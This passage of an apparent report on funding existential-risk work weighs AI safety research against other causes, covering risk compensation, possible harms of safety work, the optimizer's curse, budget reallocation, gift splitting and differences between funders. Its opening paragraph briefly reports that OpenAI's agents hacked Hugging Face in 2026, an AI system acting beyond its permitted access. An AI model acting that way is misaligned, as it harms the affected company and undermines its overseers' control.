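Under the September argument, safety staff at companies may still be useful. Staff who care about catastrophe may do the work better than people who only want good scores on safety tests, and some companies may spend more than profit requires. Past grants, on the same argument, mostly escaped the problem because commercial demand for this work was low. That changed in 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* also reports that AI companies increasingly do safety research themselves.

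The model probably overestimates how much published research companies would replace. A company that pays for a safety method bears the whole cost, while its competitors can copy anything it publishes. Each company therefore has a reason to spend less than the method is worth to the industry, and donors can fill that gap. If half of the laboratory's work is commercially useful research and companies would replace 80% of that half, the laboratory keeps 60% of its effect, or 0.32 bp per billion dollars.

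A second reaction in the same argument works like a thermostat. Alarming incidents make companies, governments and the public more willing to pay for safety, and the extra safety then reduces incidents. Research that prevents small failures may weaken the demand for rules that would prevent large ones. The argument therefore favours policy advocacy, research on how countries could verify a treaty, and alignment methods for much more capable systems. Companies may respond to advocacy with their own lobbying, but they would have to spend money on it.

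A commenter on *AI safety needs startups* doubts that fewer visible mistakes would change much, because they think money and national security drive the race and the public would be only slightly harder to mobilise. Another reason for donors to be careful with the thermostat argument is that nobody can be sure a tolerated incident will stay small.

#### When safety encourages risk

Even if a company does no safety work that donors could replace, it may respond to a safer system by taking more risk. Sam Peltzman found in 1975 that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation* applies this to AI with a simple model. Outsiders supply an amount of safety work, S, and a company then chooses how capable a system to deploy, C. Humanity survives with probability e^(−C/S). The company's expected payoff is

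e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

where k is the value the company places on a world without the system, with extinction at zero. The payoff is highest when C = S − k, or at C = 0 if S is smaller than k. The table gives results for k = 1, first with no limit on useful capability and then with nothing to gain beyond C = 3.

| Safety work, S | C chosen, no limit | Chance of survival | C chosen, limit of 3 | Chance of survival |
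|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

At first, safety work makes deployment worthwhile, which raises the risk. The risk keeps rising if there is no limit, but if there is one, further safety work eventually lowers it, as happened with aeroplanes. Nobody would fly if aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so early safety improvements led to more flights and more crashes, and later ones made each flight far safer.

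The model's author doesn't claim to know how large the effect is for AI. One commenter doubted that safety researchers and company researchers want very different things, and thought they mainly disagree about how dangerous AI is. The author replied that this disagreement changes little unless the two groups also disagree about how much safety work helps. Another commenter was more concerned about research that looks more effective than it is, because a company might then take risks the research doesn't cover. In that case, telling people how little the research achieved would reduce risk.

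### Work that does harm

Sempere's field average covers only the good that AI safety work has done, but the most serious charge against the field is that it helped start the race it warns about. According to a passage in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, alignment ideas and the communities around them played a substantial role in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and probably brought advanced AI closer. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* says the press introduced OpenAI as a company meant to keep AI from destroying the world. It also speculates that DeepMind hoped to gather the best researchers under cautious leaders, who could then check the work without having to race.

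Sempere offers donors three answers. They can fund only work that seems unlikely to do harm, such as interpretability, though the field as a whole would still advertise how powerful AI could be. They can accept some chance of harm and subtract it from the expected benefit. Or they can decide that AI already gets so much attention that a little more makes no difference. The third is fairly convincing about attention today, since investors no longer need safety researchers to tell them about AI. Even if the field has done more harm than good so far, an additional dollar could still do good.

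One might also reply that someone else would have founded these companies. In an example from Sempere's post, ten people separately release the same dangerous model. None has any counterfactual impact, because the other nine would have done the damage, but each gets a tenth of the blame under the Shapley value. The example helps in judging the founders, but a donor deciding what to fund still needs to estimate counterfactual impact.

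Research can also do harm if companies adopt it unevenly. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, published in 2026, argues that cautious companies adopt outside safety standards more readily than reckless ones. The extra tests slow the cautious companies, so the reckless ones, which release capable models with fewer protections, gain ground. The post acknowledges that this depends on how large the difference in adoption is. The argument applies more to burdensome tests than to methods that improve the product, but companies have the most reason to pay for those methods themselves. Rules that bind every company avoid both problems, which is one argument for funding advocacy.

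The student who built the career calculator suggested assuming a 10% chance that safety research raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it. This removes 20% of the expected benefit. If the possible harm is nine times as large as the possible benefit, the same 10% chance cancels the expected benefit. A commenter thought it more important for researchers to explain why earlier safety work did harm and how they will avoid repeating it. A donor considering a grant can ask the laboratory for the same explanation.

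The corrections are multiplied together, so moderate disagreements about each one produce very different results. The middle column below shows the calculation for the laboratory under the assumptions used so far.

| bp per billion dollars after each correction | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Diminishing returns: first achievements after $1 million, $10 million or $100 million | 1.2 | 1.75 | 2.9 |
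| Replacement: 10%, 30% or 80% of the effect remains | 0.12 | 0.53 | 2.4 |
| Company reactions: 20%, 60% or 100% remains | 0.025 | 0.32 | 2.4 |
| Equal harm: 40%, 10% or 1% probability | 0.005 | 0.25 | 2.3 |

The middle result is one-fortieth of the average. At 0.25 bp per billion dollars, the laboratory would save the lives of people alive today at about the same cost as the best health charities. The optimistic result is about 460 times the pessimistic one, although all three columns start from the same average.

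### Effects nobody can foresee

A more radical objection is that these corrections don't follow a grant's effects far enough. Saving a laboratory from closure changes who works where, what they publish, which companies read it and how governments respond, and those changes have consequences for centuries. If the unforeseen effects are far larger than the foreseen ones, a donor may have no reason to think a grant does more good than harm, a problem philosophers call cluelessness.

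The usual reply, that unforeseen effects cancel out, works for pure accidents but not for effects we have reasons to expect. A grant is as likely to delay a future dictator's birth as to hasten it, so those possibilities balance. But there are good arguments both that safety research slows dangerous AI and that it speeds it up, and nothing guarantees that those effects are equal.

A second reply is that extinction is permanent. Most effects of a grant fade or mix with many others, but if a grant prevents extinction this century, humanity still exists in the next. That gives the donor one lasting effect to aim for. The permanence of extinction doesn't show that the grant makes it less likely, however, and the earlier doubts about how long any reduction in risk lasts still apply. On some plausible views, the advantage of work to prevent extinction over other causes then depends on tiny probabilities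 of an enormous future.

Donors who care only about people alive today can ignore most of the distant effects, but they still face the dispute over AI in the coming decades. One commenter on the career calculation said that the hard part of working on AI is making the effect positive at all. A donor can account for this doubt by estimating the probability that a grant does good rather than harm. If the two are equally likely and would be equally large, the grant's expected value is zero. If the chance of good is instead 55% and the chance of harm 45%, the expected value is a tenth of what it would be if the grant were certain to do good.

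If 55% seems too precise, a range may be more honest. If the chance that the laboratory does good is between 40% and 70%, its expected effect after company reactions is between −0.06 and +0.13 bp per billion dollars, and the donor can't tell whether to fund it. There is less doubt about a stock of respirators, whose chance of doing good might be between 90% and 99%, which leaves at least 80% of the estimated benefit.

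## When a difference in cost-effectiveness is an arbitrage opportunity

A donor who has marginal estimates for an AI safety laboratory and a stock of respirators can ask whether moving money from one to the other would lower total risk. In finance, an arbitrage is a set of trades that costs nothing to enter, can't lose money and has some chance of making a profit. If the same share sells for $10.00 in London and $10.10 in New York, a trader can buy it in London, sell it in New York and keep the ten-cent difference.

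Donors use "arbitrage" more loosely than traders do, to mean a good opportunity that others have left unexploited. Critics object that no gift offers a guaranteed return. For existential risk, the term is more useful if defined narrowly, as a gap in marginal cost-effectiveness that lets donors lower total risk just by moving money. Like a trader's profit, this reduction in risk requires no extra money, but it is only expected, not guaranteed.

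### Equal margins

Suppose donors divide a fixed budget between programmes A and B. Moving one dollar from A to B changes total risk reduction by B's marginal cost-effectiveness minus A's. If B's is higher, the move lowers risk. With diminishing returns, each dollar moved lowers B's marginal cost-effectiveness and raises A's, so the gap narrows. Total risk is lowest when A and B have equal marginal cost-effectiveness.

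The rule extends to any number of programmes. If two funded programmes had different margins, moving a dollar from the lower-margin programme to the other would reduce risk, so the split would not be the best one. A programme should get nothing if even its first dollar would achieve less than the margin the funded programmes share. That shared margin is the funding bar for the whole budget.

In an illustrative case, two programmes have logarithmic returns, so each programme's marginal cost-effectiveness is a constant, a, divided by its budget. Neither has spent its money yet.

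| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| a | 8 bp | 2 bp |
| Planned budget | $800 million | $50 million |
| Marginal cost-effectiveness | 10 bp per billion dollars | 40 bp per billion dollars |
| Best budget | $680 million | $170 million |
| Marginal cost-effectiveness at the best budget | 11.8 bp per billion dollars | 11.8 bp per billion dollars |

The margins are equal when the budgets are in proportion to a, so A should get four-fifths of the $850 million and B one-fifth. Moving $120 million from A to B changes the total risk reduction by

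2 × ln(170 ÷ 50) − 8 × ln(800 ÷ 680) = 2.45 − 1.30 ≈ 1.15 bp

Multiplying the initial gap of 30 bp per billion dollars by $120 million would give 3.6 bp, about three times the actual gain, because the gap shrinks to zero as the money moves.

| Amount moved | A's margin, bp per billion dollars | B's margin, bp per billion dollars | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 10.4 | 25.0 | 0.63 bp |
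| $60 million | 10.8 | 18.2 | 0.95 bp |
| $120 million | 11.8 | 11.8 | 1.15 bp |
| $240 million | 14.3 | 6.9 | 0.66 bp |
| $320 million | 16.7 | 5.4 | −0.08 bp |

Moving the first $60 million from A to B achieves 83% of the possible gain, so donors who are unsure of the best split lose little by stopping early, but much more by moving too much. B's next dollar is four times as cost-effective as A's at the start, but A should still end up with four times B's budget.

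### Five conditions

A gap between two estimates is a real opportunity only if:

1. both estimates measure the same outcome;
2. somebody is able to move the money;
3. the receiving programme can use it well;
4. nobody else reacts in a way that cancels the gain;
5. the gap is larger than the likely error in the estimates.

Small failures of these conditions can remove most of the gain. Suppose B's 40 bp refer to a catastrophe that kills half of humanity, and the donor considers this half as bad as extinction. Marginal funding for B is then worth a 20 bp reduction in extinction risk per billion dollars. That is still twice the figure for A, but the best amount to move from A to B falls to $44 million, and the gain falls by 84% to 0.18 bp.

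Commitments reduce the gain by less. If A has already signed contracts for $740 million, donors can move only $60 million, but they still gain 0.95 bp. Funders' own rules and promises also limit what they can move.

B would have to grow to more than three times its planned size to absorb $120 million. If it can hire good people for only another $30 million of work, donors should move $30 million, which would lower total risk by 0.63 bp. If they move the full $120 million and B wastes the rest, total risk rises by 0.36 bp because A loses more than B gains.

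Other donors may also respond. Suppose B's original supporters see $120 million arriving and spend their $50 million on an art museum instead. B then has $120 million rather than $170 million, and the gain falls from 1.15 to 0.45 bp.

### The optimizer's curse

An analyst who compares many programmes and picks the one with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even if each estimate is unbiased. In its simplest case, three options have a true value of zero, and their estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 0.85 too high on average. With 30 options, the average overestimate is about 2, according to a textbook passage that Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

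Estimates of risk reduction vary by factors rather than by fixed amounts, so it makes sense to apply these results to their logarithms. If the estimates for three equally good programmes have errors with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude (a factor of ten), the programme with the highest estimate will typically look about seven times as cost-effective as it is, or about a hundred times if there are 30 programmes.

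The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler gave new results for three options with evenly spaced true values. The distances and overestimates below are in standard deviations of the error.

| Distance between true values | Chance of picking the best option | Average overestimate, corrected | Average overestimate, as first published |
|---|---|---|---|
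| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Even if each programme is truly ten times as cost-effective as the next, an analyst whose estimates are off by an order of magnitude will pick the wrong one about a quarter of the time.

#### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the analyst would have expected before doing the calculation. As titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, explains, the adjusted value is a weighted average:

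adjusted value = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior

α = 1 ÷ [1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²]

Suppose true cost-effectiveness has a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude among programmes, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of one order. The errors then have four times the variance of the true values, so α is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2. An estimated tenfold advantage, which is one order of magnitude, shrinks to 0.2 orders, or about 1.6-fold.

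The same formula changes how much money donors should move from A to B. In the last two columns, A stays at 10 bp per billion dollars and B's lead shrinks.

| Spread of errors relative to true values | α | A tenfold lead becomes | B's fourfold lead becomes | Best amount to move | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 1 | 10 | 4 | $120 million | 1.15 bp |
| Half | 0.8 | 6.3 | 3.0 | $85 million | 0.61 bp |
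| Equal | 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 | $44 million | 0.18 bp |
| Twice | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | $15 million | 0.02 bp |

In the last row, donors who trusted the original estimates and moved $120 million would raise expected risk by about 0.5 bp. B is still slightly better than A at the margin, but not by enough to justify more than tripling its funding.

Errors of about one order of magnitude are realistic. In the comparison of AI safety with preparation for a loss of industry, the published ranges for Model 1 imply standard deviations of 0.85 orders of magnitude for AI safety and 1.2 for preparation, and those ranges leave out the possibility that the model itself is wrong. With α at 0.2, preparation's advantage for the next dollar would shrink from a factor of 20 to 1.8 in one model and from 5,000 to 5.5 in the other. Preparation would still be more cost-effective, but the case for moving a lot of money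 to it would be much weaker.

Nobody knows how widely true cost-effectiveness varies. In principle, an analyst can work it out from a set of estimates by subtracting the variance of the errors from the variance of the estimates. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model. Andrew Gelman used one in an article published a year after Smith and Winkler's paper, which he discusses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026).

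The answer is very sensitive to the assumed error, which analysts of existential risk can't check. If a set of estimates has a standard deviation of 1.12 orders of magnitude and the errors have a standard deviation of 1.0, the true values have a standard deviation of 0.5. With errors of 0.8, α rises to 0.49 and a tenfold lead shrinks to about threefold. With errors of 1.1, α falls to 0.03 and the lead almost disappears.

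titotal lists further obstacles. If a few programmes are truly far better than all the others, the curse is weaker than the formula implies, whereas a tendency towards occasional huge errors makes it stronger. Analysts may also have corrected part of the problem already. GiveWell multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. Applying the full shrinkage on top of that would count some of the same doubt twice.

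Errors that two estimates share distort the comparison between them less than independent errors do. If estimates for two AI safety programmes both assume a 10% risk from AI, a mistake in that figure changes both by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. In the example with α at 0.2, suppose the error from the shared assumption has a standard deviation of 0.9 orders of magnitude. The remaining errors, which differ between the programmes, then have a standard deviation of 0.44 orders, and a tenfold lead shrinks to 3.7-fold instead of 1.6-fold. Gaps between programmes that address the same risk are therefore more reliable than equally large gaps between AI safety and biosecurity.

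#### When one estimate is shakier than another

Shrinking the estimates lowers the donor's expectations, but it can change the ranking only if some estimates are more uncertain than others. One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagined ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. One box is correctly labeled 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels are off by a random amount of up to 19. The highest of those nine labels was 60, so someone who trusted the labels would choose that box and get 45 coins instead of 50.

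titotal ran a similar test with 30 imaginary charities. Their true effects all came from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. The estimates for 15 well-studied charities had errors with a standard deviation of 50 lives, and those for 15 speculative ones had errors of 200. Over 10,000 runs, the highest estimate belonged to a speculative charity 93% of the time, usually wrongly. Ignoring the speculative charities altogether saved nearly twice as many lives. With the estimates multiplied by 0.8 and 0.2, the analyst picked a well-studied charity 90% of the time and was right in 75% of cases.

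This seems to favour respirators over AI safety research. A commenter on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* raises a similar worry about comparing AI safety with cash transfers. But titotal's test assumes that speculative charities are no better on average and that their true effects vary no more widely. If the true effects of speculative work also vary four times as widely, the same α should apply to both kinds.

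The test also uses bell curves, which lack the long upper tail that cost-effectiveness probably has. For example, a prior might be centred on 5 bp per billion dollars, with true values that vary by half an order of magnitude. Respirators have an estimate of 10 bp with an error of half an order of magnitude, and a laboratory has an estimate of 40 bp with an error of a whole order. Shrinking the estimates towards the prior makes their medians almost equal, at 7.1 bp for respirators and 7.6 bp for the laboratory. The expected values are further apart, at 9.9 and 12.9 bp, because the laboratory's effect is more uncertain and so more likely to be very large. The laboratory is still 1.3 times as cost-effective in expectation, down from 4 times in the original estimates.

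Donors who refuse to calculate are still subject to the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse wrong-way reductions* (2019) points out that informal judgement also involves uncertainty, possible bias and a search for the best option. Checking the programme that looks best more carefully helps more. In titotal's model, if all 30 charities had errors of 200 lives, the one with the highest estimate would save about 91 lives per million dollars. Reducing the errors to 50 would raise that to about 183, so better evaluation would save as many extra lives as doubling the budget.

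#### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, used a similar argument against some high-stakes giving in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011). He argued that people who choose charities by an explicit formula whose inputs are mostly guesses need to adjust the result with a prior, and that a formal calculation can rarely do this well. Muehlhauser applied the point to existential risk. He thought Karnofsky would be justified in some scepticism about a complex analysis that gives work on AI risk an astronomical expected value.

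How much to discount an estimate depends on the shape of the prior. Suppose true benefits follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and each estimate has an error as large as the estimate itself. An estimate of X then shrinks to X ÷ (1 + X²). An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, 10 becomes about 0.1 and 100 becomes about 0.01, so above 1, a higher estimate implies a smaller expected benefit. In a later post, Karnofsky concluded that donors can reasonably require a minimum estimated cost-effectiveness and, beyond that, pay more attention to how robust the evidence is.

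With a lognormal prior centred on 1 and α at 0.2, the same three estimates become 1, 1.6 and 2.5. Larger estimates still give larger adjusted values, but the differences between them are much smaller. The lognormal prior seems more realistic for existential risk, where programmes can differ by large factors. Under the bell curve, a benefit a hundred times the usual size is practically impossible before anyone has looked at the evidence.

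*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* is a long reply to Karnofsky, who agreed with its title in the discussion that followed. He said he had never thought that a prior rules out a very high estimate, only that the possibility of an enormous benefit doesn't by itself make a gift good or bad. He also argued that ordinary charity can reduce existential risk indirectly, so the advantage of direct work need not be astronomical. The reply's author suggested putting the prior on the share of existential risk that a dollar removes, instead of on the number of lives it saves, and guessed that direct work would still be more cost-effective. Few people were doing that work and they had not thought it through well, which left cheap improvements for a careful donor.

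That guess is about as old as Karnofsky's post, and AI safety is no longer a tiny field. But a prior on risk reduction is the right choice for donors comparing AI safety with respirators, because the value of the future cancels out. The disagreement is then about factors of ten or a hundred, which evidence can narrow, rather than 10¹⁶.

### Why gaps persist

In financial markets, an obvious chance to make free money disappears quickly because traders buy the cheap asset and sell the expensive one until the prices match. The profits also make these traders richer, so investors with good judgement control more and more of the market. If two investors start with the same sum, and one earns 20% a year while the other earns 5%, the first will have about 14 times as much capital after twenty years.

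Philanthropy has no such feedback. A donor whose grants remove 40 bp per billion dollars has no more money next year than one whose grants remove 10 bp. Coefficient Giving's budget depends mainly on the fortune of Moskovitz and Tuna, which would be the same size if all its grants had failed. A successful grantmaker could attract other people's money, but only if it can prove its success and donors choose by results. Such proof is hard to provide in global health and close to impossible for existential risk. Field-building is a partial exception, since some of the people it recruits may later give or raise money.

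Investors compete for every source of profit, because a dollar is worth the same to them whichever company earned it. Donors also differ from investors in that they care about different people, animals and outcomes, and many prefer a certain small success to an unlikely large one. Someone with unusual concerns can therefore find cheap opportunities that others have seen but don't want. The usual advice is to look for beneficiaries whom most donors ignore, such as future generations, and for strategies they avoid, such as long shots.

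Donors also have no equivalent of short selling, which lets an investor who thinks a company is overpriced bet against its shares and push the price down. If a donor thinks an AI safety programme has too much money, they can't take any of it away, and others may keep funding it for years. The donor can narrow the gap in cost-effectiveness only by adding money elsewhere.

So a gap in cost-effectiveness that has lasted for years could well be real, which would be much harder to believe of a gap in share prices. But few people have evaluated the neglected strategies that donors are advised to look for. The estimates for these strategies therefore have the largest errors, which makes the optimizer's curse worst for them.

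### When to split a gift

A donor whose gift is too small to change the margins much should give all of it to the programme with the highest margin. A $1 million gift to programme B lowers its margin only from 40 to 39 bp per billion dollars, still far above A's 10. If A and B keep their planned budgets, even a new donor with $150 million should give everything to B, because that gift would bring B's budget to $200 million, where its margin falls to 10. Beyond the first $150 million, the donor should give four dollars to A for each dollar to B, which keeps the margins equal.

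Uncertainty about which programme is best is not in itself a reason to split money between programmes. In titotal's model with 30 well-studied charities, dividing the money among the three with the highest estimates reduces the average shortfall between estimate and result from 46 lives per million dollars to 37, but it also reduces the lives actually saved from 183 to 150.

Splitting a budget can be worthwhile if small grants reveal which programmes deserve large ones. Suppose five programmes each have an independent 20% chance of being able to remove 50 bp per billion dollars, and achieve nothing otherwise. Putting $100 million into one of them removes 1 bp on average. Giving each $4 million, then putting the other $80 million into one that works, if any does, removes 2.9 bp on average. This assumes that a pilot's intermediate results, such as whether a new detection network finds pathogens,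 show whether the programme works.

Many people spread their gifts for a more personal reason: they don't want a lifetime of giving to have changed nothing. If a donor funds five projects that each have a 4% chance of success, there is an 82% chance that none succeeds. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that this concern is about the donor's own role rather than the world. In its example, a man with $1,000 to give is choosing between two health charities, each of which has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. Splitting the money cuts the chance that he achieves nothing to perhaps 25%, but if one charity has the higher expected value, splitting also lowers the good he can expect to do.

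They show that a donor who is risk-averse about their own impact can prefer an option that is worse for the world. Suppose someone can choose between two actions before a coin toss. The numbers measure how good the world will be, and x is a small bonus.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Action A | 20 | 10 |
| Action B | 10 | 20 + x |

Action A leaves the world with even odds of 10 or 20, and action B with even odds of 10 or 20 + x, so B is better. But A always adds 10, while B adds either nothing or 20 + x. A donor who wants to be sure of making a difference will choose A if x is small enough. If satisfaction grows with the square root of the difference made, the donor prefers A for any x below 20. (The paper gives 2.5, which appears to be a slip.)

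The loss can be certain when several donors think this way. In another of the paper's examples, two people can each choose a safe project that saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one that saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one of them will succeed. If both people choose risky projects, they save four lives, as they would with two safe projects, and avoid the harm, but one of them will have achieved nothing.

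Greaves and colleagues accept that people may want their own lives to be meaningful, but doubt that this can justify splitting gifts when the meaning is supposed to come from helping others. They note that the problem disappears within a group whose members care about what they achieve together, which is one reason for cautious donors to give through a shared fund.

Aversion to risk in the state of the world is different from wanting to be sure of having some influence, and may strengthen the case for preventing catastrophes. For example, someone might be able to improve policy after an election by building relationships with two political parties beforehand. Wanting to be sure of some influence would be a reason to divide the effort between them. Concern about how uncertain the country's future is would tend to favour only the party expected to govern worse, because help would matter most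 if that party won. Even without either attitude, funding contacts with both parties can be justified if a donor's first few meetings with each achieve more than the fiftieth.

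## Differences between funders

Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy both recommend that donors support Forethought, the research organisation that published MacAskill and Assadi's paper. But Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, has confirmed to Coefficient that Forethought doesn't currently fit its preferences. Other donors can therefore fund a grant that Coefficient's staff recommend but can't fund from their main source of money.

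Some of these opportunities exist because a funder faces constraints, and others because funders disagree about facts or values. While a refusal on legal grounds is no evidence against a project, the next donor has reason to worry if a funder refused it after a careful evaluation.

### What large funders leave out

In 2026 a specialist in AI safety communications and policy argued that the field needs donors who are free of institutional limits. Such donors could give quickly, take risks and put their names to public campaigns.

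The legal form of a funder's money can limit where it goes. Gifts to US charities are tax-deductible, but the law restricts how much those charities can lobby. Groups registered under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code can lobby freely, but gifts to them aren't deductible. Most money for AI safety is given as deductible gifts to charities. If a deduction saves a donor 35 cents per dollar, a $100 gift to a charity costs the donor as much as a $65 gift to a lobbying group. The lobbying group is then the better choice only if it is at least about 1.5 times as cost-effective per dollar received, which is a small difference when estimates differ by factors of ten.

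The source of the money can also matter. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, needs to be independent of the companies it evaluates, so according to the same argument it can't accept money from the OpenAI Foundation. An individual with no ties to the AI companies can fund METR without compromising its independence.

Large funders also avoid some projects to protect their reputations. According to the 2026 argument, these include protest movements and groups that represent workers or religious communities. This caution is partly justified, because one embarrassing grant can damage the other work a foundation supports. An individual donor has less to lose, but a reckless campaign would harm the field no matter who funded it.

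Many small grants aren't worth the staff time a foundation would need to evaluate them. Suppose each evaluation takes $10,000 of staff time. A $5,000 grant to a researcher might reduce risk by 30 bp per billion dollars, but the evaluation raises its total cost to $15,000 and lowers that figure to 10 bp per billion. A $1 million grant at 12 bp per billion would still achieve about 11.9 after the same evaluation. The foundation is right to prefer the larger grant, while a colleague who already knows the researcher can make the small grant without the evaluation and get the full 30 bp per billion. Evaluations are also slow, and good projects often wait three to six months for a decision.

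#### Campaign contributions

Another claim in the 2026 argument is that many small donors can influence US elections more than a few rich ones, because the law limits direct contributions to about $7,000 per donor. The Federal Election Commission's chart *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) lists a limit of $3,500 per election for an individual giving to a candidate. Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025) explains that the primary and the general election count separately, so an individual can give each candidate up to $7,000 in the cycle that ends on 3 November 2026.

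The limit applies to each candidate, so a donor who supports 20 candidates can give $140,000. Rich donors can also give $44,300 a year to a national party committee and unlimited amounts to super PACs, which spend on elections independently of candidates. The number of donors therefore matters only for money that a candidate controls, and raising $1 million of that money takes at least 143 donors.

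Whether this money is well spent depends on how much one politician can lower risk. Suppose $1 million raises a candidate's chance of winning by two percentage points. To match a programme that achieves 10 bp per billion dollars, the donations must lower risk by 0.01 bp in expectation, so the candidate's victory would have to lower it by 0.5 bp. If each of the 535 members of Congress could lower risk by that much, their combined effect would be 268 bp, more than a quarter of the AI risk that Ord estimates. An effect of 0.5 bp is therefore hard to believe for an average member, but possible for one who writes the main AI bill.

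Political giving has other drawbacks. Contributions are public, and if most of them go to one party, AI safety could become a partisan issue and lose support in the other party. Opponents can respond by giving more themselves. Donors also give up the tax deduction they could get for giving to charity, and some employees of AI companies may avoid politics because they fear looking extreme. These objections apply more to backing one party's candidates across the country than to supporting a few informed candidates in both parties.

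### Different beliefs and values

Someone who shares Ord's estimate of the risk from engineered pandemics will think that a foundation that accepts the superforecasters' much lower estimate grants far too little to work on reducing that risk.

Funders' aims differ too. According to Manifund, Tallinn's priorities include efforts to restrict AI, while Macroscopic focuses on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them.

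The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants mainly for Tallinn, has published unusually detailed evidence of disagreement. In its 2025 round, twelve evaluators worked in three groups, or tracks. Their recommendations for four organisations are shown below, from SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

| Organisation | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track |
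|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 |
| SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 |
| ALLFED | $0 | $30,000 | $0 |

A small recommendation doesn't always mean that evaluators thought poorly of an organisation, because one track may leave it to another that already funds it. But that can't explain why ALLFED received less than a thousandth of the $34.33 million recommended. In ALLFED's own models, the next dollar is far more cost-effective when spent on resilience than on AI safety. Either most of the evaluators missed a bargain or those models are too optimistic. Bates's objection to the models' costs makes the second explanation more likely, though Tallinn's focus on AI also partly explains the small amount.

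The optimizer's curse applies here too, since a project that only one of twelve evaluators likes is probably worse than that evaluator thinks. A donor has more reason to be confident if they know something the others don't, such as how a researcher performed in an earlier job.

### Trading with a donor who disagrees

Donors with different values can sometimes both gain if each gives up something they value less for something they value more. Philosophers call this moral trade. In the simplest case, two donors each plan to give $1 million to opposite sides of a political fight. If the campaigns would cancel out, both donors do better by instead giving the $2 million to a project they both like.

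Donors can also trade when they support different causes. One kind of swap suggested in the 2026 argument is for one person to fund AI safety now and another to fund a different cause later. Suppose an AI company employee wants to fund AI safety but can't sell shares until next year, and a donor who cares about farm animals has cash today. The animal donor gives $1 million to an AI safety laboratory now, and the employee promises to give $1.2 million to an animal charity next year.

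If the laboratory reduces risk by 15 bp per billion dollars this year and 10 bp next year, the trade lowers risk by 0.015 bp, whereas giving the laboratory $1.2 million next year would have lowered it by only 0.012 bp. The animal charity receives 20% more money, which is a gain by the other donor's standards as long as the extra money outweighs the harm from waiting a year.

The trade requires trust, because the employee could change their mind after the laboratory has the money. The animal donor must also have really intended to give to animals. Donors can't use swaps to exceed the limits on campaign contributions, because US law forbids contributing in another person's name, which includes repaying a friend for a contribution.

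The gains from trades based on different beliefs are less certain. If two donors both want to minimise existential risk but disagree about pandemics, each may expect to gain from a swap, but at least one of them is probably wrong. They might reduce risk more by comparing their evidence first.

### Whether a small donor can beat a large funder

According to a well-known critique of small donations, written as a deliberate attempt to argue against them, it is unclear why a donor should think a project is good if Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) hasn't funded it, or why the project needs more money if it has. Small donors who notice something new could tell the foundation, in which case a gift mostly lets the work start a few months earlier, while the foundation is still evaluating it.

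The criticised article's author replied that large funders don't run out of good projects, but fund everything above a bar, which drops slightly as they get more money. In the reply's example, rescaled to this report's unit, the first $1 billion achieves 100 bp, the next $10 billion achieves 10 bp per billion, and the next $100 billion achieves 1 bp per billion. Donors with $10 billion would average 19 bp per billion, but their last dollar would achieve 10 bp per billion, the same as a small donor's. A second $10 billion would average only 1.9 bp per billion.

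Townsend (2022) gives another argument for small gifts in *The value of small donations from a longtermist perspective*. People who care about the long-term future can always give to charities that save a life for about $5,000, so the best work to reduce existential risk should be at least as good by their standards. He also mentions opportunities that only small donors can use, such as helping people they know or funding organisations that can't accept large gifts.

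The critique and the defence conflict less than they seem to. Townsend compares donating money with spending it on kitchens and restaurants, and explicitly not with a career in direct work. If only people alive today are counted, his benchmark corresponds to 0.25 bp per billion dollars. A gift could easily beat that benchmark and still achieve much less per dollar than the large funder's average grant.

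The remaining disagreement is about what the large funder would have done. Suppose a donor gives $100,000 to a project that achieves 40 bp per billion dollars, while the large funder's next-best grant achieves 10 bp per billion. Suppose also that work loses 20% of its value for each year of delay.

| What the large funder would have done | Effect of the small gift, bp per billion dollars |
|---|---|
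| Never funded the project | 40 |
| Funded it six months later, and now makes its next-best grant instead | 13 |
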